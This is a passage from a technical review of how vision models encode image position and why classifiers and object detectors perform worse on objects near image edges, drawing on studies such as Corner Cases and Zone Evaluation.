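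One way to test whether the models use the features is to swap them between patches without changing the image. Doing so lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 24 to 31 percentage points. The models clearly depend on position, but they don't necessarily favor the center. A classifier may need position to check that a dog's ears are above its eyes, and that rule works equally well in the corner of an image.

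Many recent models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the lists of numbers that attention compares rather than adding anything to the patches. The angles depend on each patch's row and column. If each column adds 10 degrees, the rotations for columns 3 and 5 differ by 20 degrees, as do those for columns 8 and 10. The rotation's effect on the comparison depends on how far apart the patches are, not on where they are in the image, so it doesn't directly indicate which patches are near the center or the edge.

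Mannes and colleagues found that models with rotary position embeddings can tell where a patch is in the image, and that this information comes from the border. In four such models, probes placed after the first few layers identified the row or column of border patches with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy for interior patches was only 14 to 56 percent, compared with 7 percent for guessing. Presumably, a patch in the first column is recognizable because it has no neighbors to its left, much as zero padding marks the end of a row of pixels. Rotary models also recompute position from layer to layer. When the researchers switched off the rotations in the first six layers, the remaining six rebuilt 50 to 71 percent of the lost spatial structure.

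This may explain an observation that puzzled Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*. They sorted patches from many photographs into 27 groups by the similarity of their representations, then checked where in the image each group occurred. With DINOv3-Large, an encoder that learned from unlabeled images and uses rotary embeddings, patches along the top often fell into a group matched to "ceiling" and patches along the bottom into one matched to "floor", whatever they showed. The smaller DINOv3-Base had a weaker form of the problem, only at the bottom. Yu and colleagues had expected rotary embeddings to reduce such effects. The models in which Mannes and colleagues traced position to the border included a DINOv3 encoder, though not the large version.

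### Separating position from what photographers put there

If the photographs have people in the middle and sky at the top, even a perfect model will produce groups of patches with the same pattern, so a group that occurs mostly in the middle of the image isn't necessarily evidence of a bias in the model. Yu and colleagues therefore measured how closely the correct labels were tied to position and used this as a baseline. They chose COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labels for backgrounds such as grass, because its labels depend less on position than those of other common test sets. In models trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, the groups were tied to position much more closely than the labels were. In one of these models, the bottom left corner of every example image fell into the same group. Here the researchers examined the keys, which are the numbers used in attention to select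 which patches to draw information from.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content by averaging. Let a(p, x) be one of the model's internal numbers for the patch at position p in image x, let m(p) be its average at that position over many images, and let m be its average over all positions and images. Then

a(p, x) = m + [m(p) − m] + [a(p, x) − m(p)].

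The first term is the overall average, the second is the effect of position, and the third is what is particular to this image. If the overall average is 5, the top left patch averages 7, and that patch has the value 10 in one photograph, then 10 = 5 + 2 + 3. The researchers applied this to a transformer trained with labels and to DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear probe could not recover position from the third term, which confirmed that the separation worked. In both models, attention depended mostly on content, either alone or in combination with position.

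The second term combines the effect of the position embedding with the effect of photographers centering their subjects, because it contains whatever differs between positions on average. In ImageNet, the subject is usually in the middle of the picture. If a number inside the model responds to fur, its average will be higher in the middle because the animals are there, even if the model treats every position alike. Averaging over photographs whose subjects are spread evenly would separate the two effects. Mannes and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled the patches of each image but left the position signals in place, so that any remaining spatial pattern had to come from the model.

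### Traces in the photograph

A network whose design gives it no information about position could still get some from the picture. A lens bends different colors by slightly different amounts, so the green part of a picture may come out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves thin colored fringes along the edges of objects, and the direction and width of each fringe depend on where it is relative to the center of the lens. Lenses also pass less light to the corners of the picture, making them darker.

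In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2021) trained a network to identify which of 16 cells of a photograph a small patch came from. The network saw only the patch, about 5 percent as wide as the photograph, so it couldn't use the photograph's border. It was right about 21 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for guessing. It did best on detailed patches with visible color fringes and worst on smooth or blurred ones from expensive cameras. Exaggerating the fringes by slightly shrinking the green channel made it considerably more accurate, and darkening the corners also helped. Lens traces are probably a much weaker source of position information than padding or embeddings, because the network's accuracy was modest and many modern cameras correct these faults.

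The researchers used the same clues to detect cropping. They collected about 700,000 uncropped photographs from Flickr, cropped half of them to between 50 and 90 percent of their original width and height, and trained a system to tell which ones had been cropped. A network that saw 16 small patches was right 77 percent of the time. One that saw only a shrunken copy of the whole photograph, in which the fringes are too small to see, was right 79 percent of the time. The two networks together reached 86 percent. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the photographs reached 67 percent.

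The network that saw the reduced picture had to rely largely on composition. A face cut in half suggests a crop, because photographers rarely frame a face that way. To test this, Van Hoorick and Vondrick took photographs that broke the usual habits. When they tilted the camera, this network's accuracy fell from 72 percent to 58 percent, which is close to guessing. The accuracy of the network that saw patches fell from 76 to 70 percent. Each set contained at most 127 pictures, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they fit the idea that the first network had learned photographers' habits and the second had learned the faults of lenses.

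If a developer shifts a training photograph sideways to vary the subject's position, lens traces such as fringes and dark corners shift with it. They still indicate where the subject was in the original frame, which for most photographs was near the middle.

### Telling architecture from data

Padding and position embeddings make positions distinguishable, and training determines how the network uses that information. In the row of seven pixels, later layers could cancel the higher value in the middle or turn it into a preference for things there. An auditor who finds a center bias in a model therefore can't assume it came from how photographers framed their pictures.

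The simplest check is to compare a trained network with an untrained copy. The untrained copy has learned nothing from photographs, so any center bias it has must come from its design. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (2026) found that saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, lean toward the center in convolutional networks even when the weights are random. A bias that appears only after training comes from the training, but not necessarily from centered subjects. In Kayhan and van Gemert's work, ImageNet filters located objects further from the border than random filters did, but that could result from learning to recognize objects, centered or not.

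One can also hold the data fixed and change the architecture. Kayhan and van Gemert trained classifiers on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using either zero padding or full convolution, and tested them on photographs shifted diagonally by up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised average accuracy from 79.4 to 82.7 percent for ResNet-18, but only from 87.0 to 87.8 percent for the much deeper ResNet-101. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 percent with 50 training images per class, but made little difference with many. With enough examples, a network apparently learns to compensate for much of the border's effect.

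Measuring the effect of centering requires training two copies of the same network, one on centered objects and the other on the same objects spread evenly over the frame. The tester then compares how well the copies perform at every position. If only the first copy does worse near the edge, the centered data caused the weakness, but if both do, the architecture is at least partly responsible.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* comes close to this comparison. It trained networks on pairs of differently shifted crops of each image and penalized differences between the two representations. On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, the share of pictures that kept the same predicted class after a shift of up to 8 pixels rose from 70.1 to 85.6 percent, with no loss of accuracy. On ImageNet it rose only from 89.5 to 90.2 percent. The method changed the training objective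 as well as the crops, so the gain can't be credited to the data alone. A shift of 8 pixels is a quarter of the width of a CIFAR picture but less than 4 percent of the width of a standard ImageNet input, far too little to move a centered dog into the corner.

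## ImageNet classifiers when the object is moved to a corner

To find out how ImageNet classifiers handle objects in a corner, Fatima, Jung and Keuper built the test set Hard-Spurious-ImageNet for *Corner Cases*.

The researchers copied the contents of the annotators' box around each object in ImageNet's validation photographs. A program then erased the object from the photograph and filled the hole with plausible background, and the result was resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers resized the copied box to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it in the center or top right corner of either the object's own background or one from a random photograph. The three sizes, two positions and two types of background give twelve conditions, each with 50 images per class for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The correct answer is always the pasted object.

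ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified 76.1 percent of the ordinary validation photographs correctly. Its accuracy on the pasted images, in percent, was much lower:

| Object width (share of image) | Own background, center | Own background, corner | Random background, center | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels (6%) | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 84 pixels (14%) | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
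| 112 pixels (25%) | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

Moving a small object to the corner of its own background lowers accuracy by 6 points, while shrinking a centered object from 112 to 56 pixels lowers it by 27. On random backgrounds, position changes accuracy by less than two points for small objects and not at all for large ones. The paper concludes that size affects accuracy far more than position does, and the table clearly supports that for this network.

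The comparison somewhat understates the effect of position for large objects, because they can't move as far. A 112-pixel square in the corner fills a quarter of the image and touches the image's middle. The square's center is 56 pixels from that point both horizontally and vertically, compared with 84 pixels for the smallest square.

All three sizes are small for ImageNet, where objects fill about half of the image by the paper's estimate, but they are not unrealistic. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) puts the average object at 14 percent of the image in Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes whose backgrounds give strong clues to the label. The 84-pixel square fills about the same share.

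### How size and position affect reliance on the background

In its original photo, a sea lion appears with water, which the classifier has learned to associate with sea lions. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on backgrounds with the object removed, and every model identified the missing object more often than chance. A small object leaves more of the background visible and provides less detail. In one example from *Corner Cases*, a network recognized a tench, a kind of fish, in the center of the image but classified it as a zucchini when it was off-center.

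The paper's main claim is that models depend most on the background when the object is both small and far from the center. One test is the share of correct answers a model loses when a random background replaces the original. The ResNet-50 in the table loses 77 percent with small objects in the center and 78 percent with small objects in the corner, so position hardly matters. With large objects, it loses less than 30 percent in either place. Position matters more for some other networks. MViTv2, a vision transformer, loses 56 percent with 84-pixel objects in the center and 72 percent in the corner.

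In a second version of the test set, the researchers pasted nine dog breeds and a box turtle onto backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as "snorkel" or "volleyball". ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, could often identify those classes from the background alone. Moving 112-pixel objects from the center to the corner lowered its accuracy only from 83.2 to 79.8 percent when the objects were on their own backgrounds, but from 45.4 to 17.0 percent when they were on the misleading ones. This is the paper's best evidence that position and background interact, because the objects and their size are the same in both comparisons.

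The effect was weaker in other models. ResNet-50 lost 7 points in the corner on the misleading backgrounds and about 1 point on the original ones. CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention, did slightly better in the corner at this size. The researchers chose the backgrounds by testing ConvNeXt-Base, which may be why that network shows the largest effect.

Fatima and colleagues also compared ImageNet's classes and found that ConvNeXt-Base could identify a class from the background alone more often when the class had lower center and size scores. The correlation was weak, as expected, since classes differ in many other ways. It doesn't show that framing caused the reliance on backgrounds, because some objects, such as snorkels, are both small and almost always photographed in the same surroundings.

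### How a better score can hide a worse blind spot

Developers often alter training images at random to give a network more variety, which they call data augmentation. *Corner Cases* compared the plain ResNet-50 with one whose training included random distortions, erased rectangles and mixtures of two photographs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.1 to 80.3 percent. On random backgrounds, however, the augmented network did worse in the corner at every size:

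| Object width | Center, plain | Center, augmented | Corner, plain | Corner, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 8.7 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 84 pixels | 28.4 | 33.3 | 27.4 | 20.0 |
| 112 pixels | 46.6 | 45.1 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

With small objects, augmentation made the network more accurate in the center, but the network lost more than a third of its correct answers in the corner. With large objects, the plain network had no accuracy gap between the two positions, while the augmented network had a gap of nearly 9 points. When objects appeared on their own backgrounds, augmentation raised accuracy in both positions, but more in the center.

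A headline score averages over all test images, so it can rise while accuracy in a rare condition falls. Suppose a share s of the test images show small objects in the corner of an unusual background and the rest are ordinary photographs. The augmented network gains 4.2 points on the ordinary photographs and loses 2.5 points on the others, so its overall score changes by

4.2 × (1 − s) − 2.5 × s.

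This is positive until s reaches about 63 percent. In ImageNet, objects are rarely in the corners, so s is close to zero, and the augmented network would score higher on the test even if its accuracy on small corner objects fell to zero.

The paper also benchmarked another ResNet-50, which scored 80.2 percent on ordinary photographs, almost the same as the augmented one. With 112-pixel objects in the corner of random backgrounds, it scored 55.6 percent, compared with the augmented network's 36.4. A developer who chose between them by ImageNet accuracy would not see this 19-point difference. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2023) found a similar problem with background color. It grouped small test pictures by that color and found that high overall accuracy did not guarantee consistent accuracy across the groups, even after data augmentation.

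*Corner Cases* suggests that standard augmentation does not address misleading backgrounds and may even emphasize them. CutMix, one of the methods in the recipe, could have this effect because it pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label between them by area. If a 56-pixel square from a picture of a dog lands on a picture of a volcano, the training label becomes 94 percent "volcano" and 6 percent "dog". Hard-Spurious-ImageNet contains very similar images, but the only correct answer is "dog". This can't be the whole explanation, because CutMix should also hurt accuracy on small objects in the center, where it rose.

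Stronger augmentation doesn't always lower accuracy in the corner. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on ten models, training each three times. A small vision transformer recognized 6.4 percent of small corner objects on random backgrounds when trained with a lighter augmentation recipe and 9.9 percent with a heavier one, which also improved its accuracy in the center. For a large transformer, the two recipes gave about the same result in the corner. Both recipes included CutMix, so the comparison doesn't test the explanation above. But it does show that the ResNet-50 result, which comes from one network per recipe, doesn't hold for augmentation in general.

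### How far to trust pasted objects

Pasting a rectangle includes a strip of the object's original background and creates a visible border. Resizing every box to a square also squashes long objects such as snakes. To check the effect of the rectangles, Fatima and colleagues cut objects out along their outlines instead. With small objects on their own backgrounds, ResNet-50 then scored 29.3 percent in the center and 24.3 percent in the corner, compared with 45.8 and 36.7 percent for the same objects in rectangles. Accuracy was still lower in the corner, but it fell in both positions. Fatima and colleagues attribute the drop to inaccurate outlines, especially of small, thin objects such as insects. The strip of background may also have contained useful clues.

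The filled-in backgrounds have their own faults. The program removed only the objects that annotators had marked, so a picture could contain both an unmarked original object and the pasted one. The filling is also usually in the middle, where the subject was. A centered object covers part of it, while an object in the corner covers real background and leaves all the filling visible.

In *SI-Score*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) defend pasted test images by noting that other researchers had trained excellent segmentation models on similar ones. They also recommend comparing models with each other rather than giving much weight to absolute scores. By that standard, the differences between center and corner are fairly reliable, since both conditions contain pasted objects. The drop from 76.1 percent on ordinary photographs to 38.6 percent on small centered objects is harder to interpret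 because it combines the effects of object size and pasting.

*Corner Cases* tested only one off-center position. Nauen and colleagues divided the image into a 3-by-3 grid and measured accuracy with the object in each cell. They define center bias, here a property of the model's accuracy, as

center bias = 1 − (average accuracy in the eight outer cells) / (accuracy in the center cell).

A model that is right 50 percent of the time when the object is in the center and 38 percent of the time when it is elsewhere has a center bias of 1 − 38/50, or 24 percent. ResNet-50 had that same center bias, and the ten models ranged from about 18 to 24 percent. Accuracy was generally lowest in the four corners. It was slightly higher on the right than on the left, even though training had flipped half of the images at random, so the top right corner may be a little easier than the left corners.

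Yung and colleagues used a much finer grid of 441 positions, with objects that covered 20 percent of the image. Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy near the edges than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet scores, possibly because the transformers don't use zero padding. At the outermost positions, up to three-quarters of the object could be outside the frame, so these results partly measure how well a model recognizes objects with missing parts. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier study that used the same images, found that networks trained on more data were less sensitive to position and improved most when the object was in the outer parts of the image.

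Szabó and Horváth shifted whole photographs instead of pasting objects. They moved 100 ImageNet photographs by hand until the object touched the border, wrapping whatever left one side around to the other. A ResNet-50 that scored 72.1 percent on ImageNet's test images got only 5 percent of the shifted ones right. Retraining on randomly shifted photographs raised this to 61 percent but lowered its score on the ordinary test images to 66.75 percent. The drop to 5 percent is hard to reconcile with *Corner Cases*, where large objects lost less than 2 points in the corner of their own background. Wrapping also rearranges the background and leaves a seam, though Szabó and Horváth argue that the seam did not cause the drop, because smaller shifts also created one and barely changed the predictions. *Corner Cases* is still the better guide to the size of the effect, because it used 50,000 images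 per condition rather than 100.

### What training on off-center objects changes

Fatima and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all twelve conditions. Accuracy on small objects against random backgrounds rose from 11.8 to 54.6 percent in the center and from 6.8 to 54.5 percent in the corner. The network was therefore capable of recognizing small objects in the corner, but its earlier training had not taught it to. However, the new training images had the same pasted rectangles as the test images, so part of what the network learned may have been to look for a rectangle and ignore the rest of the image.

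Nauen and colleagues' method is less open to this objection. During training, it cuts objects out along their outlines and pastes them onto other backgrounds at random positions and sizes. It reduced ResNet-50's center bias from 24.0 to 16.4 percent and slightly improved its score on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most of the models also did better on independent test sets that contain no pasted objects. The improvement can't be credited to position alone, since the method also varies size and background.

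A smaller experiment changed only the placement of the training objects, using a small vision transformer and TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Training on objects concentrated near the middle gave 79.7 percent accuracy on test objects near the middle and 77.2 percent on those near the border. Training on evenly spread objects gave 80.4 and 79.5 percent. Centered training widened the gap from about 1 point to 2.5 points. The effect is small, but it is the most direct evidence here that centering in the training data causes some of the weakness near the edge.

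### Learning from the middle of the visual field

Centered training images can also help a model learn to recognize objects. *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that human vision is sharpest in the middle of the visual field, so people turn their eyes toward whatever interests them. A head-mounted camera records the whole scene equally sharply, and models trained on such videos recognize objects poorly.

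The researchers took about 64 million frames from Ego4D, more than 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Eye trackers had recorded where the wearer was looking for only 45 of those hours, so the researchers used a separate model to predict it for the rest. They cropped a square around the gaze point in each 540-by-540-pixel frame. They then trained a ResNet-50 without labels, rewarding it for giving similar representations to crops from nearby moments in the same video and different ones to other crops. They trained a second copy on whole frames. Finally, they used linear probes on the frozen networks to measure how well each could recognize objects in standard datasets.

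Training on the crops raised accuracy on ImageNet from 49.0 to 50.6 percent. The gain was much larger for pet breeds, from 34.9 to 47.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten broad classes, accuracy fell slightly, from 79.6 to 78.7 percent. The researchers suspect that the background, like water around a boat, is often enough to tell such classes apart.

Crops 336 pixels wide worked best for ImageNet-like categories and for recognizing individual objects, while 224 pixels worked better for fine distinctions such as breeds. At 336 pixels, the network relied more on the object and less on the background. At 112 pixels, it relied more on the background and less on the object, presumably because the crops no longer contained whole objects. Recognition of scenes, such as kitchens or streets, got steadily worse as the crops became smaller.

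Exact gaze direction mattered little for most tasks. Crops around the predicted gaze beat crops from the middle of the frame by less than one point on average. The exception was recognizing individual objects, where accuracy rose from 62.8 to 67.0 percent, mostly because of one dataset. The middle of the frame is a reasonable substitute for gaze because a wearer's head already points roughly toward what the wearer is looking at.

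These gains are compatible with the weakness that *Corner Cases* found. Cropping removes clutter and makes objects larger, which helps a network learn what they look like. But the datasets used to measure the gains mostly show large, centered objects, and the researchers used a center crop when testing on most of them. They did not test objects in the corner, so a network could benefit from this training and still miss a deer at the edge of the frame.

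## Object detectors near the edge of the image

Object detectors also do much worse near the edge of the image. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap in 10 detectors and traced it mainly to how objects near the edge look. Their position seems to matter much less, whereas ImageNet classifiers often lose accuracy when the same object moves to a corner.

### Average precision in five zones

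A detector gives each box a class and a confidence score. Testers compare each box with the annotators' box by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. A detected box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap reaches a threshold such as 0.5.

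The usual measure of a detector's performance is average precision. Testers put the boxes from all images into one list and sort it by confidence, as *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) explains. They go down the list and, at each correct box, note the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Suppose a test set contains four deer and a detector returns five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed deer counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69 percent. The COCO version also averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and over all classes.

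Zone evaluation computes the same measure separately for different parts of the image. For an image of width W and height H, Zheng and colleagues define a series of nested rectangles:

R_i = the rectangle from (r_i W, r_i H) to ((1 − r_i) W, (1 − r_i) H), with r_i = i/(2n).

With n = 5, the values of r_i are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. R_0 is the whole image, and each later rectangle is inset by another tenth of the width and height on each side. A zone is what remains of one rectangle after removing the next, so the first four zones are rings. The innermost zone runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions and covers 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the image. The score for a zone uses only the annotated and detected boxes whose centers lie in it.

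The researchers tested GFocal, a detector from 2020, on VOC (short for PASCAL VOC), COCO and three smaller datasets for practical uses. They trained it separately for each one. The column headings give each zone's share of the image:

| Dataset | Whole image | Outermost (36%) | Second (28%) | Third (20%) | Fourth (12%) | Innermost (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 52.2 | 34.3 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 56.1 |
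| COCO | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| Face masks | 71.3 | 60.4 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Fruit | 76.6 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 83.8 |
| Helmets | 49.7 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 47.8 |

On VOC and COCO, the score for the whole image is higher than the score in any of the four outer zones, which together make up 96 percent of the area. This is possible because average precision counts objects, not area, and many objects have their centers in the innermost zone. They do so partly because photographers aim at them and partly because the center of a large object can't be near the border. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023), an earlier version of this work, reports that leaving out only the central 1 percent of the image lowered the VOC score from 51.9 to 46.7. It also proposes weighting the zones by area, which gives 39.8 instead of 52.2 for the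 VOC scores in the table.

The number of objects in each zone can't be the whole explanation, however. On the face mask dataset, the score for the whole image is higher than the score for any zone, which no weighted average of the zones could produce. The borders between zones are a likely reason. If a face has its center just outside the innermost zone and the detected box has its center just inside, the face counts as missed in one zone and the box as a false alarm in the other, although the box is correct over the whole image. This makes zone scores somewhat too low to compare directly with the score for the whole image. Comparing zones with each other is safer, and the outermost zone does worst on all five datasets even though it has only one border where this can happen.

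### When the subject is not in the middle

The helmet dataset has the smallest differences between zones, with scores from 45.9 to 50.6. Its pictures show heads and helmets on construction sites, usually near the top of the image rather than in the middle.

When Zheng and colleagues divided the same images into five horizontal strips instead of rings, the scores varied much more. GFocal scored 52.8 in the second strip from the top and 36.6 in the bottom strip. The variance of the scores, the average squared distance from their mean, rose from 3.0 for the rings to 30.5 for the strips. For fruit, the variance was higher for the rings (56.2) than for the strips (20.8). A detector can therefore look equally accurate across the image under one division and not under another, so a tester needs to choose zones that fit how people took the pictures.

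The strip scores also suggest that the image border is not the main cause of the weakness. If it were, the top strip should score about as low as the bottom one, but it scored 44.7. When the researchers divided VOC images into 121 squares, the squares with more objects similarly tended to have higher scores.

### How detectors compare

Detectors differ in how they produce candidate boxes. Dense detectors, such as GFocal and the YOLO series, make predictions at every point of a grid laid over the image. Cascade R-CNN first proposes regions and then refines them in several stages. Sparse detectors, such as DETR, start with a small set of candidates and use attention to fit them to the objects. The following scores are for COCO. The YOLOv8-s scores come from results that Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) published with their code.

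| Detector | Type | Whole image | Outermost | Innermost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Sparse | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 | 15.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Multi-stage | 40.3 | 30.9 | 44.2 | 13.3 |
| GFocal | Dense | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 | 12.7 |
| Deformable DETR | Sparse | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 | 14.9 |
| GFocal, larger network | Dense | 46.1 | 37.0 | 49.3 | 12.3 |
| YOLOv5-m | Dense | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 | 10.7 |
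| YOLOv8-s | Dense | 44.9 | 33.4 | 48.5 | 15.1 |

DETR and GFocal have the same score for the whole image, but GFocal is slightly better in the outermost zone and DETR is better in the innermost. Deformable DETR and the larger GFocal differ in the same way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that attention may favor central objects during training, but they say they don't know which part of a detector's design is responsible.

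YOLOv8-s doesn't fit the pattern, because it is a dense detector with a gap as large as those of the sparse ones. YOLOv5-s, its predecessor in the same size class, scored 28.8 in the outermost zone and 38.4 in the innermost. YOLOv8-s gained 4.6 points at the edge and 10.1 in the middle, so the gap widened as the overall score improved. The choice of detector matters less than the zone. Detectors with equal overall scores differ by about one point at the edge in each of the two pairs, while every detector in the table loses more than 10 points between the middle and the edge.

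### Three experiments on the cause

Large objects are easier to detect and tend to have boxes near the center of the image, so size could explain the gap. To test this, Zheng and colleagues sorted objects into size ranges, computed the zone scores within each range and averaged them. They did this for GFocal, Cascade R-CNN and Deformable DETR, using ranges of several widths. At every width, the innermost zone scored more than 10 points above the outermost.

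The second experiment tested position. The researchers cut all 14,976 objects out of VOC's 2007 test photographs, scaled them to the same size and placed them in a 3-by-3 grid on a black 600-by-600-pixel image. The middle cell was among those where GFocal did worst. The researchers note that this conflicts with Szabó and Horváth's experiment, in which a classifier failed on most of 100 photographs shifted toward the border.

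The grid doesn't cover the positions closest to the border. The center of an outer cell is 100 pixels from the border, or 17 percent of the image's width, which would put it in the second zone rather than the outermost. The result therefore shows only that moving an object moderately far from the middle does no harm.

The third experiment compared the detector's internal activations for central and border objects. The researchers divided each photograph into a central rectangle, half as wide and half as high as the image, and the border region around it. They averaged the activations over each object's box, then averaged the results for each class and size range, separately for central and border objects and for training and test photographs. The averages for test objects were closer to those for training objects from the same region than to those from the other region.

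This comparison alone doesn't separate appearance from position. The work on padding showed that a network's internal numbers can include information about an object's position, which could explain the difference between central and border objects. The researchers returned to the grid and scored objects from the center and the border of the original photographs separately. Objects photographed in the center scored higher in every cell, in all five datasets. Since both groups occupied the same cells on the same black background, neither their position in the grid nor the scene around them can explain the difference.

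The weakness near the edge thus comes from the objects that people photograph there. If the park service cropped its pictures so that a deer at the edge ended up in the middle, the detector would probably still do worse on it than on a deer photographed in the middle. A tester who pastes well-photographed deer near the edge may therefore find no loss of performance and wrongly conclude that the detector will handle the deer that actually appear there.

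### What could make edge objects look different

Zheng and colleagues don't identify the difference. They describe it as imperceptible to people, but they didn't test whether people can see it. They name blur, noise and objects hidden behind others as possible factors, but say they couldn't measure these because detection datasets rarely label them.

Cut-off parts are an obvious possible explanation, because a large object's box can be centered near the border only if the frame cuts off part of the object. Unusual poses could also matter, because photographers choose the moment and angle to suit their subject, not the other objects in the picture.

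The scaling in the grid experiment may also have exaggerated the difference found there. An object that was small in the photograph has little detail, so enlarging it makes it blurry. Large objects don't fit near the border, so the border group probably contained more of these enlarged objects. Scaling can't account for the original gap, which remained among objects of similar size.

There is little direct evidence on how objects cut off by the image edge affect detectors. *Deep Learning-Based Tracking and Lineage Reconstruction of Ligament Breakup* (2026) tested their influence in images of liquid breaking up. Masking every object that touched the boundary, in both training and testing, changed detection scores only moderately and in no consistent direction. If these objects had been much harder to detect than others, removing them should have raised the scores. But fragments of liquid have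 no standard shape, so cutting off part of one may affect detection less than cutting off a deer's head.

*ROD-Dataset* (2026) compares recent YOLO detectors on obstacles that pedestrians meet in the street. It reports that one of them found cars that were only partly in the frame, with confidence scores of 0.75 to 0.95. A current detector can therefore still detect a familiar object when part of it is cut off. However, these are only examples, and the comparison itself uses scores for the whole image rather than separate scores for its edges.

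With better labels, researchers could test why detectors perform differently on objects at the edge and center of an image. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding groups of objects on which a detector fails, describes each detected object by properties such as how sharp it is, how much of it is visible and whether the frame cuts it off. Such descriptions could be used to compare edge and center objects that are equally sharp and equally complete. If the performance gap disappeared, differences in sharpness and completeness would explain it.

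### When position does matter

Despite the grid result, detectors can learn to favor certain positions. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* trained GFocal on VOC without the labels of any objects in the left half of the image. Half of the training images were mirrored at random, so every object had a chance to appear on the right. The detector scored 28.9 on the left and 42.0 on the right. When the test photographs were mirrored, the scores switched sides, although the objects were the same. The problem was hard to see in the score for the whole image, which was 40.9.

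Training usually treats everything outside the labeled boxes as background. This detector may therefore have learned to reject objects on the left, which would bias it more than seeing few of them. Ordinary photographs contain fewer objects near the edge than in the middle, but the labels there are correct. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers let each object on the left provide only one training example instead of the usual several, and the detector still scored almost as well on the left (42.8) as on the right (44.5).

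Padding can also create a position effect. *Mind the Pad* (2020) found that a traffic-light detector with zero padding had blind spots at certain places in the image. With mirror padding, which fills the border with reflected pixels, the detector found traffic lights in those places. Its average precision rose from 80.2 to 83.2 percent at the most lenient overlap threshold and from 49.6 to 57.0 percent at the next. According to the paper, small objects are especially sensitive to the irregularities that padding causes.

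For the objects in COCO, padding seems to be a smaller part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues replaced the zero padding in GFocal's final layers with full convolution, which makes the response independent of position. The gap between the innermost and outermost zones shrank only from 12.7 to 10.8 points, and the scores in both zones fell. The earlier layers kept their zero padding, so this test doesn't rule out a larger effect from padding.

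Some newer detectors accept a text prompt instead of a fixed list of classes. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to insert objects into photographs of streets. They made 2,000 copies of each selected scene, each with an object at a random place on the road. Grounding DINO, one of these detectors, repeatedly missed objects in some areas and found nearly all of them in others. An object's location mattered more than its type, and the weak areas remained when every inserted object was a robot.

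The weak areas changed with the scene, the prompt and the detector, and some were well inside the image, so this is not the same as a center bias. Moving the object also changed its surroundings, because one part of a road may be darker or more cluttered than another. The researchers left out places where the generator's 512-pixel working area would not fit, so they didn't test objects right at the border. The study shows that newer detectors can have blind spots tied to location, but it doesn't update the zone scores, which describe detectors from 2023 and earlier.

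### Giving edge objects more weight in training

During training, a dense detector like GFocal compares many candidate boxes with the annotators' boxes. Candidates that overlap an object enough become positive examples, which teach the detector what the object looks like. Zheng and colleagues required more overlap in one part of the image, which left fewer positive examples there. This increased the center bias when they did it near the border. When they did it in the center, the detector became better near the border than in the middle.

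This result fits the appearance explanation, even though the researchers chose the examples by position. Objects that look like edge objects are mostly at the edge, so removing examples there also gives the model less training on objects that look that way. The result also means that the objects' difficulty alone doesn't determine the gap, since the amount of training can outweigh it.

Their remedy does the opposite and makes the requirement more lenient toward the border. A candidate box at (x, y) becomes a positive example if

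overlap ≥ t − γ α(x, y), where α(x, y) = 2 max(|x − W/2|/W, |y − H/2|/H).

Here t is the usual threshold and γ sets the strength of the correction. The weight α is 0 at the center of the image and 1 at the border. For a candidate at mid-height and 0.4 of the image width left of center, α is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If t is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the required overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.34, so more candidates around an object there count as examples.

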